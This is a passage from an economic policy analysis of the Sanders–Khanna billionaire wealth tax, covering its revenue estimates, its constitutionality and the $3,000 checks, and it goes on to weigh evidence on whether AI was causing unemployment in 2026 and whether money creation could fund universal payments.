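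The sponsors' figure of $959 billion looks too high given the bill's income limits. It would fund about 320 million payments of $3,000, enough for 94% of Americans. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Recovery Rebates in the American Rescue Plan Act of 2021 (Senate Version)* projected that the $1,400 checks, which had the same limits, would cost $416 billion. That is about 297 million payments, which would cost $891 billion at $3,000 each. The population has grown a little since 2021, but a smaller share of people would qualify now because wages have risen and the limits have not.

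Gioino's figures imply a lower cost of about $750 billion, based on the sponsors' household test. The cost under the bill's text is probably between the two estimates.

### What else the bill would pay for

The checks account for 22% of the spending that Sanders and Khanna list. The other costs are for ten years.

| Use | Cost in billions |
|---|---|
| Reversing cuts to Medicaid and the Affordable Care Act | $1,100 |
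| The $3,000 checks | $959 |
| Building, repairing and preserving over 7 million affordable homes | $856 |
| Limiting families' child care costs to 7% of income | $700 |
| Home care through Medicaid for older and disabled people | $300 |
| Dental, vision and hearing care in Medicare | $290 |
| A minimum salary of $60,000 for public school teachers | $152 |
| Total | $4,357 |

The total would use almost all of the $4.4 trillion that the sponsors expect from the tax. If the tax raised less, Congress would have to cut the programmes, find another source of money or borrow.

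More than half of the total would go on health care and housing, both of which Sanders had pressed Musk about in December. Sanders's bill relies mainly on public services, which would continue after the one-time check was spent. Some would be much larger than any the government runs now. According to Wilford, annual funding for the Housing Trust Fund, a federal programme for affordable homes, would rise from $577 million to about $86 billion.

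### Is a federal wealth tax constitutional?

The Constitution has separate rules for direct and indirect taxes. Indirect taxes, such as import duties, must work the same way in every state. Congress must apportion direct taxes, which means setting a total and dividing it among the states by population. The Supreme Court has never fully explained how to tell the two kinds apart, according to the Congressional Research Service.

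Apportionment would make this tax unworkable. In ABA Journal's *Is the proposed wealth tax constitutional?*, law professor Daniel Hemel explains that if Alabama had 1.5% of the population, it would have to supply 1.5% of the revenue. On the first-year estimate, that share would be about $5.5 billion. If Alabama's billionaires owned $4 billion in total, taking all of it would not cover the state's share. A state without billionaires could not pay any of its share.

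The law professor Jonathan Turley considers the bill "flagrantly unconstitutional". In *Eat the Rich*, Turley (2026) relies on the Sixteenth Amendment of 1913, which lets Congress tax incomes without apportionment. He is right that the amendment covers only income, but Congress would need the amendment only if a wealth tax is a direct tax, which Turley does not argue. Thomas Jipping and Preston Brashers of the conservative group Advancing American Freedom argue in The Washington Times (2026) that a wealth tax is direct, because they define direct taxes as taxes on people or property.

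Some originalist scholars, who interpret the Constitution by its meaning when it was adopted, support this conclusion with history. Duties and excises apply to transactions, whereas a wealth tax applies to people merely because they own something. On this view, apportionment stopped groups of states from voting to tax assets found mostly in other states, such as Southern tobacco plantations or Northern ships. A billionaire tax would raise a similar concern, since much of the money would come from a few states, including Khanna's own.

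Defenders of wealth taxes read "direct" more narrowly. Glogower (2024) argues in *The Constitutional Limits to the Taxing Power* that the founders agreed only that the word covered taxes on persons and on land. The apportionment rule came from a bargain over how many seats Southern states would get in the House for the people they enslaved, and Glogower concludes that nobody meant it as a major limit on federal taxation. Johnsen and Dellinger (2018) also argue that a national wealth tax should be among Congress's options.

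Early case law favours the tax's defenders. In *Hylton v. United States* (1796), the Supreme Court upheld an annual tax on carriages that Congress had not apportioned. *Amici Urge Supreme Court to Uphold Mandatory Repatriation Tax*, a legal brief in Tax Notes, argues that every justice who gave an opinion on the question in *Hylton* thought only head taxes and real-estate taxes were direct. Opponents answer that the justices may have regarded the carriage tax as a sales tax spread over several years. The Court read "direct tax" narrowly for about a century, until *Pollock v. Farmers' Loan & Trust Co.* (1895) struck down an income tax on the ground that it was partly a direct tax. The Sixteenth Amendment overturned that result for income but did not settle whether a tax on wealth must be apportioned.

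Even the narrow reading doesn't fully protect the Sanders–Khanna bill, because net worth includes land. A court could still decide that a tax on total wealth is different from a land tax, or uphold the tax only on other kinds of property.

The Court's recent decisions are more encouraging for opponents. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the justices upheld a one-time tax on American shareholders' portion of foreign companies' undistributed profits. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Declines to Decide Whether Sixteenth Amendment Requires "Realization" to Tax Income* (2024) explains that the majority stressed its ruling did not address taxes on "holdings, wealth, or net worth". But four of the nine justices wrote or joined opinions concluding that Congress can tax gains without apportionment only once the owner has realised them, for example by selling. Those justices would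 probably also require apportionment for a tax on an asset's whole value.

The bill would also be difficult to defend as an income tax. According to a passage from *Moore* quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the government's lawyers thought a net-worth tax "might be considered a tax on property, not income".

Law professors Brooks and Gamage had advised Sanders on earlier wealth tax plans. In *The Indirect Tax Canon, Apportionment, and Drafting a Constitutional Wealth Tax* (2021), they suggested that Congress write the tax as an excise on accumulating and keeping extreme wealth, since courts have often deferred to Congress's choice of form. They also recommended a fallback clause that would turn it into an apportioned tax if courts rejected the excise. Residents of poorer states would then face higher rates, and the federal government would send those states money to compensate.

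The Sanders–Khanna bill uses neither safeguard. It taxes the net value of assets and has no fallback. A fallback would be hard to write for a tax on billionaires alone, because some states would have nobody to tax. Turley's "flagrantly" overstates how settled the law is, but a Supreme Court with views like those in *Moore* would probably strike the tax down.

Such a ruling would not cancel the checks. The rebate does not depend on the tax, and under a general provision of the tax code, the rest of the code stands if a court strikes down one part. Taxpayers usually have to pay a federal tax before they can challenge it in court, so a ruling would probably come long after the Treasury had sent the checks. The government would already have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on them, and it might also have to refund the tax the billionaires had paid.

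## How much the tax would raise

Sanders and Khanna expect their tax to raise $4.4 trillion over ten years. The Tax Foundation estimates about $3.3 trillion, and Kyle Pomerleau of the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, estimates about $2.3 trillion. Most of the gap comes from different guesses about how much wealth billionaires would keep off their tax returns. These guesses are hard to check because a 5% rate would be the highest among wealthy countries, above Spain's top rate of 3.5%.

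### The sponsors' estimate

Saez and Zucman started with Forbes magazine's running list of billionaires, which showed 938 Americans worth a total of $8,189 billion on 1 January 2026. A 5% tax on that sum is $409 billion. They subtracted 10% for avoidance (legal ways of reducing taxable wealth) and evasion (illegal ones), which leaves $368.5 billion for the first year, or about 1.2% of GDP.

They then assumed that billionaires' wealth would grow at the same pace as the economy. Their letter to Sanders doesn't give a rate, but three weeks later, in a letter estimating the revenue from Senator Warren's rival tax, Saez and Zucman (2026) used 4% a year. That consists of 2% inflation, 0.6% population growth and 1.4% real growth per person. At 4%, ten years of revenue come to 12.01 times the first year's:

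$368.5 billion × (1.04¹⁰ − 1) ÷ 0.04 ≈ $4.4 trillion

The letter to Sanders gives the ten-year period as "2026-2037". This is probably a mistake, since twelve years of revenue would come to about $5.5 trillion.

Saez and Zucman expect billionaire fortunes to keep up with the economy even after losing 5% a year to the tax, because those fortunes have been growing about five percentage points faster than the economy. If they stopped outpacing the economy and grew by 4% a year before the tax, their total would shrink slightly each year, and the tax would raise about $3.6 trillion over ten years even with only 10% avoidance and evasion.

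Saez and Zucman were more cautious in the letter to Warren. They assumed that taxable fortunes would grow by 1% a year under a version of her tax with a 6% rate on billionaires, compared with 4% under a 3% rate. A 5% rate is two-thirds of the way from 3% to 6%, which suggests growth of about 2%. At that growth rate, the Sanders–Khanna tax would raise about $4.0 trillion.

The result also depends on the stock market. *California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman, 2026) puts the wealth of US billionaires at $4,358 billion at the end of 2022, when the same method would have given first-year revenue of $196 billion. By 1 July 2026, the country's 982 billionaires were worth a total of $8,826 billion, which would give $397 billion. The sponsors' estimate starts from billionaire wealth that had risen by 88% in three years, and a fall in technology shares could undo much of that rise.

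Forbes may also be missing some billionaires. Large fortunes usually follow a regular mathematical pattern, and Boll and colleagues found far fewer Californians worth between $1 billion and $4.5 billion than the pattern predicts. Including the missing people would add 28% to the wealth of the state's billionaires. If the same were true nationally, the tax could raise roughly $90 billion more in its first year, assuming 20% avoidance and evasion among the missing billionaires. But more than half of the missing Californians would be worth less than $1.5 billion, and some could fall below the bill's $1 billion threshold.

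### Why the critics expect less

In their analysis for the Tax Foundation, Watson and Durante changed the assumption about avoidance and evasion. They used a semi-elasticity of taxable wealth of –8, which means that each percentage point of wealth tax reduces reported taxable wealth by roughly 8%. Because each point applies to what the earlier ones have left, a 5% tax reduces reported taxable wealth by 1 − e^(−8 × 0.05), or about 33%. This lowers the revenue over ten years from $4.9 trillion, the estimate with no avoidance or evasion, to $3.3 trillion.

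Warren's presidential campaign used a semi-elasticity of –8 in 2020, and Saez and Zucman reached the same number in their letter to her, so it did not originate with opponents of wealth taxes. They assumed that households would escape 15% of a 2% tax, and called this "a large response in light of existing estimates". Yet they had told Sanders to expect a loss of only 10% from a 5% tax, which corresponds to a semi-elasticity of about –2.

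Saez and Zucman have a reason for treating the two bills differently. Warren's tax would cover about 260,000 households, while the Sanders–Khanna tax would cover only about 1,000, whom the IRS could audit much more thoroughly. But a higher rate also increases the incentive to avoid the tax. Someone who kept $1 billion off their return would save $20 million a year under a 2% tax and $50 million under a 5% tax.

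Pomerleau's estimate of $2.3 trillion is 47% of what the tax would raise without avoidance or evasion. Watson and Durante explain that he assumes stronger responses than they do and also accounts for existing avoidance. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls his estimates of people's responses widely accepted.

A semi-elasticity measures only how people react to a new tax, so it leaves out existing avoidance. Someone who has already moved shares into a trust to escape the estate tax, or who hides income from the IRS, may never report the assets involved for a wealth tax either. The tax base would then be smaller than Forbes's total from the start. If people responded to the new tax as the Tax Foundation assumes, the base would have to start about 30% below Forbes's total to reduce revenue to $2.3 trillion.

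Federal tax records suggest that the tax could raise much less than Forbes's wealth estimates imply. Balkir, Saez and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?*, matched Forbes's annual list of the 400 richest Americans to their tax returns. When people on the list died and left taxable estates, the estates were worth on average only about 30% of Forbes's estimates. If the wealth reported on annual wealth tax returns were equally low, the tax would raise about $120 billion in its first year.

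That would be too pessimistic, because people can spend decades giving away wealth or moving it into trusts before they die. An annual tax would apply to what they own now, and the bill would count some of the trusts. Even so, the study covers American billionaires dealing with the IRS, and Saez and Zucman both worked on it. Its findings are hard to reconcile with a loss of only 10%.

Estimates for other American wealth taxes also suggest larger losses. Penn Wharton Budget Model (2019) calculated that Warren's tax, as then proposed, would raise $4.8 trillion over ten years with no avoidance, $2.7 trillion on its central assumptions and $1.4 trillion with extreme avoidance. The central estimate is 44% lower than the estimate with no avoidance. A similar loss would reduce revenue from the Sanders–Khanna tax to about $2.8 trillion.

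*Taxing Wealth in the United States* (Holtzblatt and Garriga, 2025), a paper from the non-partisan Tax Policy Center, estimated that a 1% tax on wealth above $50 million would raise $1.9 trillion over ten years after accounting for avoidance and evasion. The Tax Policy Center (2025) also estimated that a tax of 5% above $50 million and 10% above $250 million would raise $6.8 trillion, which is only about 3.6 times as much money from rates five to ten times as high.

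### How people responded to other wealth taxes

Saez and Zucman took their average semi-elasticity of –8 from studies of four countries. The results vary so widely that none is close to the average.

In Sweden, David Seim (2017) looked for a cluster of taxpayers who reported wealth just below the level at which the tax began. A larger cluster indicates that more people trimmed their reported wealth to avoid the tax. In Denmark, Katrine Jakobsen and colleagues, including Zucman, compared changes in wealth among households after a reform that began in 1989 and cut the wealth tax for some more than others. According to Saez and Zucman's summary, a 1% tax reduced reported wealth by less than 1% in both countries, where banks and other institutions report people's assets directly to the tax authority.

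The Danish result is less reassuring over a longer period. In the published version of the study, the very wealthy responded more than the moderately wealthy. The researchers' model also implied sizeable long-run effects on the wealth of the richest, because people who save less each year fall further behind what they would otherwise have owned.

Juliana Londoño-Vélez and Javier Ávila studied Colombia's wealth tax. Crossing a threshold there could raise the tax on a person's whole wealth, as crossing $1 billion would under the Sanders–Khanna bill. Enforcement was weaker than in Scandinavia, and a 1% tax reduced reported wealth by 2% to 3%.

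The Swiss estimate is much larger. Swiss cantons set their own wealth tax rates, and Marius Brülhart and colleagues studied how reported wealth changed when the rates did. Saez and Zucman cite an early version of the study, in which a 1% tax reduced reported wealth by 23% to 34%. In the published version, the reduction is 43%, according to Boll and colleagues.

Saez and Zucman averaged 0.5% for Sweden, 0.5% for Denmark, 2.5% for Colombia and 28.5% for Switzerland to get 8%. Switzerland accounts for almost 90% of the result. Without it, the average would be about 1.2%, and a 5% tax would lose about 6% of its revenue and raise $4.6 trillion over ten years. With the newer Swiss figure of 43%, the average would be 11.6%, and the tax would lose 44% of its revenue and raise about $2.7 trillion. The sponsors and the Tax Foundation differ largely over how much weight to give Switzerland.

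Saez and Zucman call the Swiss study an outlier. The cantons changed their rates only slightly, so estimating the effect of a full percentage point requires a lot of extrapolation, and Swiss banks don't systematically report assets. These are good reasons to give the study less weight. But the other studies also require extrapolation to estimate the effect of a 5% tax, and none of them covered people as rich as those this bill would affect.

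### Moving away and hiding wealth

About a quarter of the Swiss response came from people moving between cantons, but Americans could not avoid a federal tax by moving between states. In Spain, every region except Madrid introduced a wealth tax, and the number of wealthy taxpayers in Madrid rose by 7.5% relative to the other regions. Boll and colleagues report that this implies a semi-elasticity of 8 to 10 from moves alone, though some people falsely claimed a second home in Madrid as their residence.

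American billionaires also respond to state taxes. Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson, whom Boll and colleagues cite, found that a state estate tax reduces the number of Forbes 400 members who die in that state by 35%. But moving from California to Florida is much easier than leaving the United States.

Moves between countries seem to be rarer. EconoFact, a site where academics write about economic policy, says that migration between countries in response to tax differences appears small. Using Danish and Swedish records, Jakobsen and colleagues (2024) found that a one-percentage-point rise in the top wealth tax rate reduced the number of wealthy people by less than 2% in the long run. The tax would be harder to escape in the United States than in Denmark or Sweden, because leaving it behind would require giving up citizenship and paying the bill's 60% exit charge. Critics who apply the Spanish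 or Swiss migration figures to a federal tax would therefore overstate the loss.

How easily billionaires can hide wealth depends largely on the kind of asset. About 65% of California billionaires' wealth at the end of 2025 was in large holdings of listed shares that they must disclose to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator. These are easy to find and value. If the national share is similar, billionaires would have to keep nearly all of their other wealth off their returns for hidden or undervalued assets alone to cause a 33% loss.

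That seems unlikely, so the critics' estimates also depend on other routes for avoiding the tax, such as gifts to relatives, trusts and private foundations. The bill leaves some of these open. Saez and Zucman's 10% would be possible if Congress closed them and the IRS enforced the law well, but $4.4 trillion looks closer to the best case than to the most likely result.

Kent Smetters, who directs the Penn Wharton Budget Model, told Fortune (2026) that almost all the wealth taxes countries have repealed raised 0.3% of GDP or less. Switzerland's wealth tax, however, raised 1.2% of GDP in 2022, the same share that Saez and Zucman expect the billionaire tax to raise from fewer than 1,000 Americans.

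But most European wealth taxes exempted businesses that their owners helped run, which would have excluded most of Musk's fortune. Holtzblatt and Garriga calculate that exempting such businesses, pensions and the value of homes above $1 million would cut an American wealth tax's revenue by about 45%. The Sanders–Khanna bill has no such exemptions, so Europe's low revenue is partly a reason not to add them.

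### Does a 5% tax take the whole return?

Watson and Durante's objection that a 5% tax takes the entire return on an asset earning 5% a year applies even more strongly to safer investments. According to the Hoover Institution, where Benjamin Jaros works, he and William Dougan use the return on a risk-free asset to convert wealth tax rates into equivalent taxes on investment income. If a government bond pays 4%, a 5% wealth tax on it is equivalent to a 125% tax on its income.

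Supporters reply that billionaires earn much more than that. Saez and Zucman cite real growth of 6.5% a year since 1982 for the fortunes of the richest 400 or so Americans, and Boll and colleagues update that figure to 6.9% as of July 2026. A fortune growing at 6.5% would still grow under the tax but lose about four-fifths of its real gain.

But the 6.5% describes a group whose members change. Forbes drops people whose fortunes shrink and adds founders whose companies grow rapidly, so the group's average grows faster than the wealth of a typical person already on the list. The figure is therefore a poor guide to what an individual billionaire can expect to earn, but it is more useful for predicting revenue, because newcomers build their first billion before the tax applies to them and then add to the tax base.

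The critics' point still affects revenue, because people who expect to lose most of their return have less reason to keep saving. Watson and Durante expect some billionaires to spend more, which would permanently remove that money from the tax base. But it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars, and Boll and colleagues think the four richest Californians probably give far more to charity than they spend on themselves. Donations could reduce revenue more than personal spending would, since the Forbes 400 gave away only about 0.6% of their wealth a year in 2018–2020 and could easily give more.

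Even the tax's supporters expect a high rate to shrink the fortunes it taxes in the long run. Boll and colleagues estimate that the rate that would eventually raise the most money is 1 ÷ (1 + d + e), where d is how long the average billionaire dollar has faced the tax, which they put at 15 years, and e is the semi-elasticity without its minus sign. If e is 2, roughly what Saez and Zucman's 10% implies, that rate is 5.6%. If e is 8, it is 4.2%, and a 5% tax would eventually raise slightly less than a 4% tax.

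Reason's *The Sanders-Khanna 'Billionaire Tax' Would Make All Americans Poorer* also argues that forcing large shareholders to sell would leave companies with less capital to invest and hire workers. Selling existing shares doesn't take money out of a company, but the share price could fall, and the company might then raise less from issuing new shares. Watson and Durante expect foreign investors to replace some of the lost American saving. More of the profits would then go abroad, to owners who don't pay the tax.

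Neither the sponsors' estimate nor the Tax Foundation's $3.3 trillion estimate includes the effect of slower growth on revenue from other taxes. EconoFact notes that predictions of such effects depend on what the government does with the money.

### What billionaires pay now

Sanders and Khanna justify the tax partly by saying that billionaires pay a lower effective tax rate than the average truck driver, teacher or nurse. An effective tax rate is the tax someone pays divided by their income, so the comparison depends on which taxes and income it includes.

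Sanders compared a tax rate of 1.3% for Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, with 13.3% for the average registered nurse, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg's figure matches one that ProPublica published in 2021, which divided his federal income tax by the growth in his wealth. A nurse's tax rate is normally calculated as a share of her pay, and it would be lower if the growth in value of her house and pension counted as income.

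Balkir and colleagues made a fairer comparison. They matched 98% of the Forbes 400 to tax records for 2010–2020 and counted taxes at every level of government, including the corporate tax on companies the billionaires own. They measured these taxes as a share of "economic income", which includes an owner's share of business profits even if the business pays no dividends. In 2018–2020, the richest 400 or so Americans paid 24%, compared with 30% for the whole population and 45% for people with the highest earnings from work.

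Billionaires now pay a lower tax rate than everyone else mainly because much of their income never appears on their personal tax returns. For the richest 100, taxable income was only a third of economic income. Their companies paid out little in dividends, and many of their private businesses reported losses for tax purposes but profits in their own accounts. The top 400 paid about 30% in 2010–2017, much the same as everyone else, but their rate fell after Congress cut the corporate tax in 2017.

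The economist David Splinter disputes these results. According to the Cato Institute, he raises the estimated tax rate for the top 400 from 24% to 38% and lowers the population's from 30% to 25%. He adds three points to the top 400's rate by excluding some capital gains that he thinks the study double-counts, and another three by including state and local taxes missing from the data. The largest adjustment, eight points, comes from dividing family fortunes among the relatives who own them, since Forbes may list as one fortune what siblings and children report on separate tax returns.

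Splinter's lower rate for the population comes from counting benefits such as Social Security as income and subtracting refundable tax credits from taxes. A working nurse receives few of those benefits, so these changes would probably lower her rate by less than the average. She would still pay a lower rate than the billionaires if Splinter is right about the 38%, and the sponsors' claim would be wrong. The claim is plausible on Balkir and colleagues' figures, though these don't include a separate rate for nurses.

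Even if the sponsors are right, the comparison supports a much smaller tax than theirs. Boll and colleagues report that the top 400 paid 24% of their economic income in tax, equal to 1.3% of their wealth each year, so their economic income was about 5.4% of their wealth. An annual wealth tax of about 0.3% would have raised their rate to the national average of 30%. A 5% tax would take about 92% of their economic income on top of the 24% they already pay. Many could still afford it because this measure of income leaves out most of the rise in share prices, but a tax that high needs another justification, such as reducing billionaires' power or paying for public services.

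### What the tax could pay each person

If Congress dropped the bill's other programmes and divided each year's revenue equally among the country's roughly 340 million residents, each person would receive about $1,080 in the first year, or $90 a month, under the sponsors' revenue estimate. Pomerleau's first-year figure is only approximate because the table uses the same rate of revenue growth in every case.

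| Estimate | Share of revenue lost | Ten-year revenue | First-year revenue | First-year payment per resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No avoidance or evasion | 0% | $4.9 trillion | $409 billion | $1,200 |
| Saez and Zucman | 10% | $4.4 trillion | $369 billion | $1,080 |
| Watson and Durante | 33% | $3.3 trillion | $274 billion | $810 |
| Pomerleau | 53% | $2.3 trillion | $192 billion | $560 |

Under Saez and Zucman's assumptions, the payment would rise to about $1,460 by the tenth year, worth about $1,220 after inflation. In the first year, a family of four would receive about $4,300 by their estimate and about $2,300 by Pomerleau's.

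Even the highest of these payments is well short of the $3,000 Khanna suggested as a starting point. Paying every resident $3,000 a year would cost about $1 trillion annually. That would require a 12.5% tax on the billionaires' $8.2 trillion in the first year, even if nobody avoided it.

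## Would the checks need a tax? Musk's claims about jobs and inflation

Musk implied in his post that the government could create the money for the checks without taxing him or anyone else. That would work only if AI and robots produced enough extra goods to hold prices down. He also assumed that AI was causing unemployment, which was his reason for proposing the checks.

### Was AI causing unemployment in April 2026?

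In April 2026, the best evidence that AI was reducing employment came from payroll records and concerned workers in their early twenties. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. It compared young people in jobs highly exposed to AI, such as software engineering and customer service, with people of the same age in less exposed jobs. After generative AI came into wide use, employment among exposed workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% relative to the others. The comparison accounted for changes affecting a whole company, so general hiring cuts at some firms would not explain the result. Employment among experienced workers held steady.

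Studies of the whole workforce found no such effect. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution found no "discernible disruption" to jobs since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, as Nolan (2025) reported. In March 2026 two economists at the AI company Anthropic, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, found no detectable rise in unemployment among workers highly exposed to AI, according to Digital Applied (2026). The Stanford institute SIEPR compared the most exposed fifth of workers with the least exposed fifth, using data that run into 2026. Unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.85 points in the least exposed.

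These findings are compatible. Workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, and a graduate who can't get a programming job may take a job in a shop. Employment in programming then falls without any rise in unemployment.

Employers linked more than 27,000 job cuts to AI in the first quarter of 2026, 40% more than a year earlier, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, whose figures the Miami Herald reported. That is about half a percent of the layoffs and dismissals in a typical quarter, since US employers make roughly 1.7 million a month. A company's stated reason is also weak evidence of why it cut jobs, because blaming AI may sound better to investors than admitting to poor sales or overhiring.

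Musk didn't say when the unemployment would arrive. If he meant it had already arrived by April 2026, the evidence supported his claim only for young people in certain jobs.

### What the figures showed by December

The payroll gap had widened to 19% by June 2026, according to *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81, a 19% gap). Roughly half of the gap therefore reflects growth in the less exposed jobs.

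Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had. The declines were largest where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI mainly helps workers.

Higher interest rates are the main rival explanation. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly unemployment insurance claims up to October 2025 to estimate the risk of unemployment in each occupation. In occupations exposed to AI, the risk began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT launched in November, and levelled off after the launch. It also tracked the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Exposure to AI seemed to have a large effect after the launch, but that effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included interest rates.

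Their study can't settle the question for new graduates, who often have no previous job and so can't claim unemployment insurance. To cover that group, Frank and colleagues examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward were entering AI-exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and the gaps appeared before ChatGPT launched.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they found remains when they account for exposure to interest-rate rises, and that it kept growing well after rates peaked. But they acknowledge that it shrinks when they account for education and is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They call their results descriptive and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Interest rates probably explain much of the weakness in 2022, but are a less convincing explanation for a gap still widening in 2026.

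If AI were keeping recent graduates out of work altogether, their unemployment should have jumped in the summer of 2026. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant increase in the government's household survey, even after counting graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking. It compared graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August with those in the same months of earlier years, with older graduates and with young people without degrees. Yale's Budget Lab also found no link between AI use and employment or unemployment in an October analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

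The national unemployment rate was 4.0% in November, with 6.9 million people unemployed, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). That rate makes the job market look stronger than it was. Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and that the rate fell only because people left the labour force. The labour force had shrunk by a million in a year. Retirement and lower immigration can also shrink it, so the decline alone is weak evidence about AI's effect on jobs.

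The country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005–2019 trend would imply, according to a report covered in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers warned that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom might account for part of the gap.

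Employers were also blaming AI more often. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese summary of Challenger's figures, gives 142,393 AI-related cuts from January to November, 21% of all announced cuts and 160% more than in the same months of 2025. Even if all those people had still been out of work in November, they would have made up only 2% of the unemployed.

Total announced job cuts fell by 41% over the same period, to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). But more than half of that decline came from government, where cuts had been unusually high in 2025, so the decline doesn't show that AI was harmless. The companies that cited AI for cuts in November included insurers and consumer-goods makers as well as technology firms. Procter & Gamble, for instance, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

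AI could also reduce pay without reducing the number of jobs. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study for the investment firm Apollo, found that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in occupations where people use AI heavily, with no detectable effect on employment. It estimates the lost income at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers. The payroll study found changes in employment but little change in base pay, so neither result is secure. If the $28 billion is right, replacing it would take less than a tenth of what Sanders and Khanna expect their tax to raise in its first year.

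### Forecasts of mass unemployment

Musk's case depends mainly on what AI will do next. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. In July 2026 McCrory, the company's head of economics, wrote that he saw no "significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). The two statements are compatible because Amodei was forecasting the years to 2030, while McCrory was describing the data so far.

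Peter Orszag of the investment bank Lazard took a middle position in March. According to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026), he said AI had not affected the labour market "all that much to date", but bet that it increasingly would over the next five years. The labour economist Guy Berger is more sceptical of mass unemployment. In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (2026), he is "reasonably confident" that AI won't keep unemployment at 2009–13 levels for longer than that slump did. But he expects falling pay and costly changes of career for many people.

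Federal Reserve Chair Kevin Warsh declined to choose among the AI scenarios he described in November, which he called illustrations, not forecasts. According to Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026), they ranged from an economy close to full employment to one in which automation pushes unemployment well above its full-employment level.

The mild effects measured so far are only a limited guide to later ones. Frank and colleagues note that the length of task leading AI models can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. Employment figures for 2025 therefore reflect the effects of much weaker systems than employers had by the end of 2026. Companies also take time to reorganise around a new tool, so a larger effect could still come.

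Widerquist thinks Musk has picked the wrong problem. He points out that after half a century of automation, unemployment is no higher than in the 1960s, while low wages, inequality and insecure work have got worse. He argues that people needed a universal income long before generative AI, and that the case for it doesn't depend on Musk's forecast.

### How new money affects prices

Economists link money to prices with the equation of exchange:

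MV = PY

M is the money supply, Y is the quantity of goods and services the economy produces in a year, and P is their average price. V, the velocity of money, is the number of times a year that the average dollar is spent on those goods and services. Both sides measure a year's total spending, so the equation is true by definition. In 2026 the United States had roughly $23 trillion of money, counting cash, bank deposits and similar savings, and a GDP of about $32 trillion, so V was about 1.4.

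Using the equation to predict prices requires an assumption about V. If V stays at 1.4 and the money supply grows by 10%, total spending grows by 10%, and prices hold steady only if output also grows by 10%. Musk expects output to grow faster than the money supply, which would make prices fall.

V does change, however. In 2020 the US money supply grew by about a quarter, but consumer prices rose by only 1.4%, because people stuck at home saved much of the money. They spent more of it later. A government that saw stable prices in the first year of Musk's checks could therefore wrongly conclude that the checks would not cause inflation.

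Creating new money would also lead to interest costs. The Treasury would normally borrow to pay for the checks, and the Federal Reserve would create money to buy the bonds. Much of that money would end up as deposits that banks hold at the Federal Reserve, which pays interest on them. At a rate of 4%, each trillion dollars of deposits would cost $40 billion a year.

### A worked example of $50,000 a year

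Musk did not say how large the checks would be. If each of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States received $50,000 a year, for example, the checks would cost $13.5 trillion annually, or 42% of GDP. That is nearly double total federal spending today.

The sponsors estimate that the billionaire tax would raise $369 billion in its first year, enough to cover the checks for ten days. It therefore couldn't fund a universal high income of this size, and Khanna never said it could.

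If the government created all the money instead, the money supply would grow by 59% in the first year. With V unchanged, output would also have to grow by 59% to keep prices stable. If people spent each new dollar only once that year, output would still need to grow by 42%. The US economy normally grows by 2% to 3% a year. This table shows the first-year payment that different growth rates would support, with stable prices and V at 1.4.

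| Growth in output | New money | Payment per adult |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $0.6 trillion | $2,100 |
| 10% | $2.3 trillion | $8,500 |
| 30% | $6.9 trillion | $25,600 |
| 59% | $13.5 trillion | $50,000 |

Even the $2,100 is optimistic. Banks create most new money when they make loans, and the table assumes that they create none.

The required growth rate would fall over time, because the same $13.5 trillion would be added each year to a larger money supply. After ten years there would be nearly seven times as much money as at the start, so output would also have to be nearly seven times as large. That would take average growth of about 21% a year.

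Musk has predicted growth on that scale. According to the Miami Herald, he thinks Tesla's Optimus robot could multiply economic output by 10 to 100. A tenfold increase could absorb about 15 years of these checks. But Optimus was not ready for mass deployment in April 2026. And in an economy ten times as large, $50,000 would no longer count as a high income, so keeping the checks generous would take much more money.

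Limiting the payments to unemployed people would make them far cheaper. Paying $50,000 to each of the 6.9 million people who were unemployed in November would cost $345 billion a year, slightly less than what the sponsors estimate the tax would raise. The cost would be higher than this because some people would leave low-paid jobs to qualify. The payments would also no longer be a universal income.

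### When new money would not raise prices

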